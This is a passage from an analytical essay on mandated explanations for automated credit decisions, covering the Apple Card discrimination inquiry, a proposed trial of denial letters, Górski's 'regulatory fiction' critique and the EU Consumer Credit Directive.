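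An experiment would be worthwhile because the mandate's cost per person helped depends on how often the letters lead to corrections. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2013 that 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. At that rate, roughly 500 of 10,000 refused applicants would have such errors. If the letters lead one in ten of those 500 to get an error corrected, 50 people benefit, at a cost of $2,000 each on the invented figures above. If only one in a hundred does, the cost is $20,000 each. Reasonable people could support the mandate at $2,000 per person but oppose it at $20,000.

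A large lender could find out within a year or two whether more specific denial letters help applicants. It could randomly send two lawful versions, one with standard phrases and one that names the specific entries in the applicant's file, then count how many people in each group correct an error or get a loan. To detect a rise in later approvals from 10% to 12%, it would need about 3,800 people in each group. The trial wouldn't show what happens without any letters, because US lenders can't legally stop sending them.

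### The Apple Card inquiry

Apple launched a credit card in August 2019, and Goldman Sachs decided who got one. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference. An Apple co-founder reported something similar, and many people concluded that the algorithm discriminated against women.

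The New York State Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants for the Apple Card, from the card's launch until the first complaints. It used regression analysis, which compares people while holding other factors constant, and it also read several thousand pages of records and interviewed people who had complained. The department found no evidence of intentional discrimination or disparate impact (*Report on Apple Card Investigation*, 2021). Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

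The regulator did criticise how Goldman Sachs treated its customers. When the regulator asked, the bank could name the factors, such as income, debts and missed payments, behind its decision on everyone who had submitted a discrimination complaint, but it hadn't told the customers. Federal law required it to explain refusals, but not the size of a credit limit it had granted. The bank also made customers wait six months to appeal, but dropped that rule because of the publicity.

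In this case, explaining would have taken little effort, since the bank already had the reasons, and it might have prevented much of the anger. But it couldn't have shown whether the bank discriminated. An explanation of one woman's credit limit would have mentioned her credit history whether or not the bank treated women unfairly. The regulator could check for discrimination only by comparing hundreds of thousands of applications.

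The New York State Department of Financial Services acknowledged that credit histories partly reflect past discrimination. The comparison of women and men with the same credit history therefore left out any disadvantage already in that history.

In June 2020 Apple and Goldman Sachs started a programme called Path to Apple Card, which gives some refused applicants step-by-step instructions for getting approved, such as paying off overdue balances. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved, with nearly a third of applicants on track for approval within weeks. The bank chose whom to invite and promised approval to anyone who completed the steps, so these apparently much better results are hard to compare with FinRegLab's tests, in which fixing four named factors got only 13% of refused applicants approved. There was also no control group, so some participants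 might have improved their credit without the programme.

### Whether technical explanations are a "regulatory fiction"

Some lawyers think the problem is the kind of explanation firms give. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that technical explanations of credit scores often create a "regulatory fiction", in which a lender formally complies with the law but the customer learns nothing useful. Developers designed tools such as Shapley values to improve their models. A customer who reads that her age contributed 40% to her refusal still doesn't know whether the lender was allowed to count it, or what she can do about it.

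Górski compares a lender to a judge. People expect a judge to set out the facts and the law and show how they lead to her decision, not to describe which neurons fired during the trial or even what mood she was in. If she relies on an expert witness, she can't simply write that the expert had decided. Likewise, a bank that buys a credit score should have to justify its refusal using the facts of the case, the contract and the law.

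Górski makes a legal argument and does not measure what customers understand. Górski wants lenders to add a legal justification to the technical explanation, so this is not an argument for weaker mandates. The technical explanation is still necessary because a bank could write a lawful justification based on an applicant's debts when the model had actually lowered her score because of where she shops. Only someone who knows which factors the model used could tell that the justification was false.

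The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, according to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026). It requires lenders to give consumers a clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Unlike the GDPR's rules, it therefore also covers loans that an underwriter reviews. Górski argues that the directive also displaces Article 86 of the AI Act for consumer credit, since that article applies only where no other EU law provides a right to an explanation. If so, the uncertainty about when Article 86 takes effect matters less to people applying for ordinary consumer loans.

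### Harm that mandates may prevent

Defenders of mandates reply that experiments on individual explanations miss much of the benefit, because a lender that knows it will have to explain its refusals may never buy a model it can't explain. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) makes this case for Britain, arguing that protections like the EU's would put the burden on firms rather than their customers, and that firms would need systems that are "explainable by design".

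There is some indirect support for this. Górski cites research in which banks tended to prefer simpler models that were accurate enough, and argues that firms have much less reason to make their systems explainable when no law requires it. But banks might also choose simple models because they are cheaper to run and easier for staff to use. And if a mandate does deter complex models, it deters good ones as well as careless ones. Based on the figures from the 2012 credit files, a lender that switched to using only five factors would approve more people who later default.

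Explanations also make complaints possible. Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, notes that someone with an unexpectedly low credit score may want reasons so that she can change her behaviour or prepare a lawsuit. Despite its title, Metikoš's (2025) column *A Procedural Sedative* calls the right to an explanation one of the most important remedies people have against AI. A few complaints can help many people if they lead a regulator to examine the whole model. The Apple Card complaints started such an inquiry, but they began when couples compared their limits, and they were partly about the lack of an explanation.

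Deterrence is hard to measure because nobody records the models that lenders decided not to use. Britain has loosened its rules on automated decisions just as the EU has extended its own, so researchers may be able to estimate deterrence over the next few years by comparing which models lenders adopt in each place and how many customers get a wrong decision reversed. They would also need data from before November 2026, because lenders in the two places differ in other ways.
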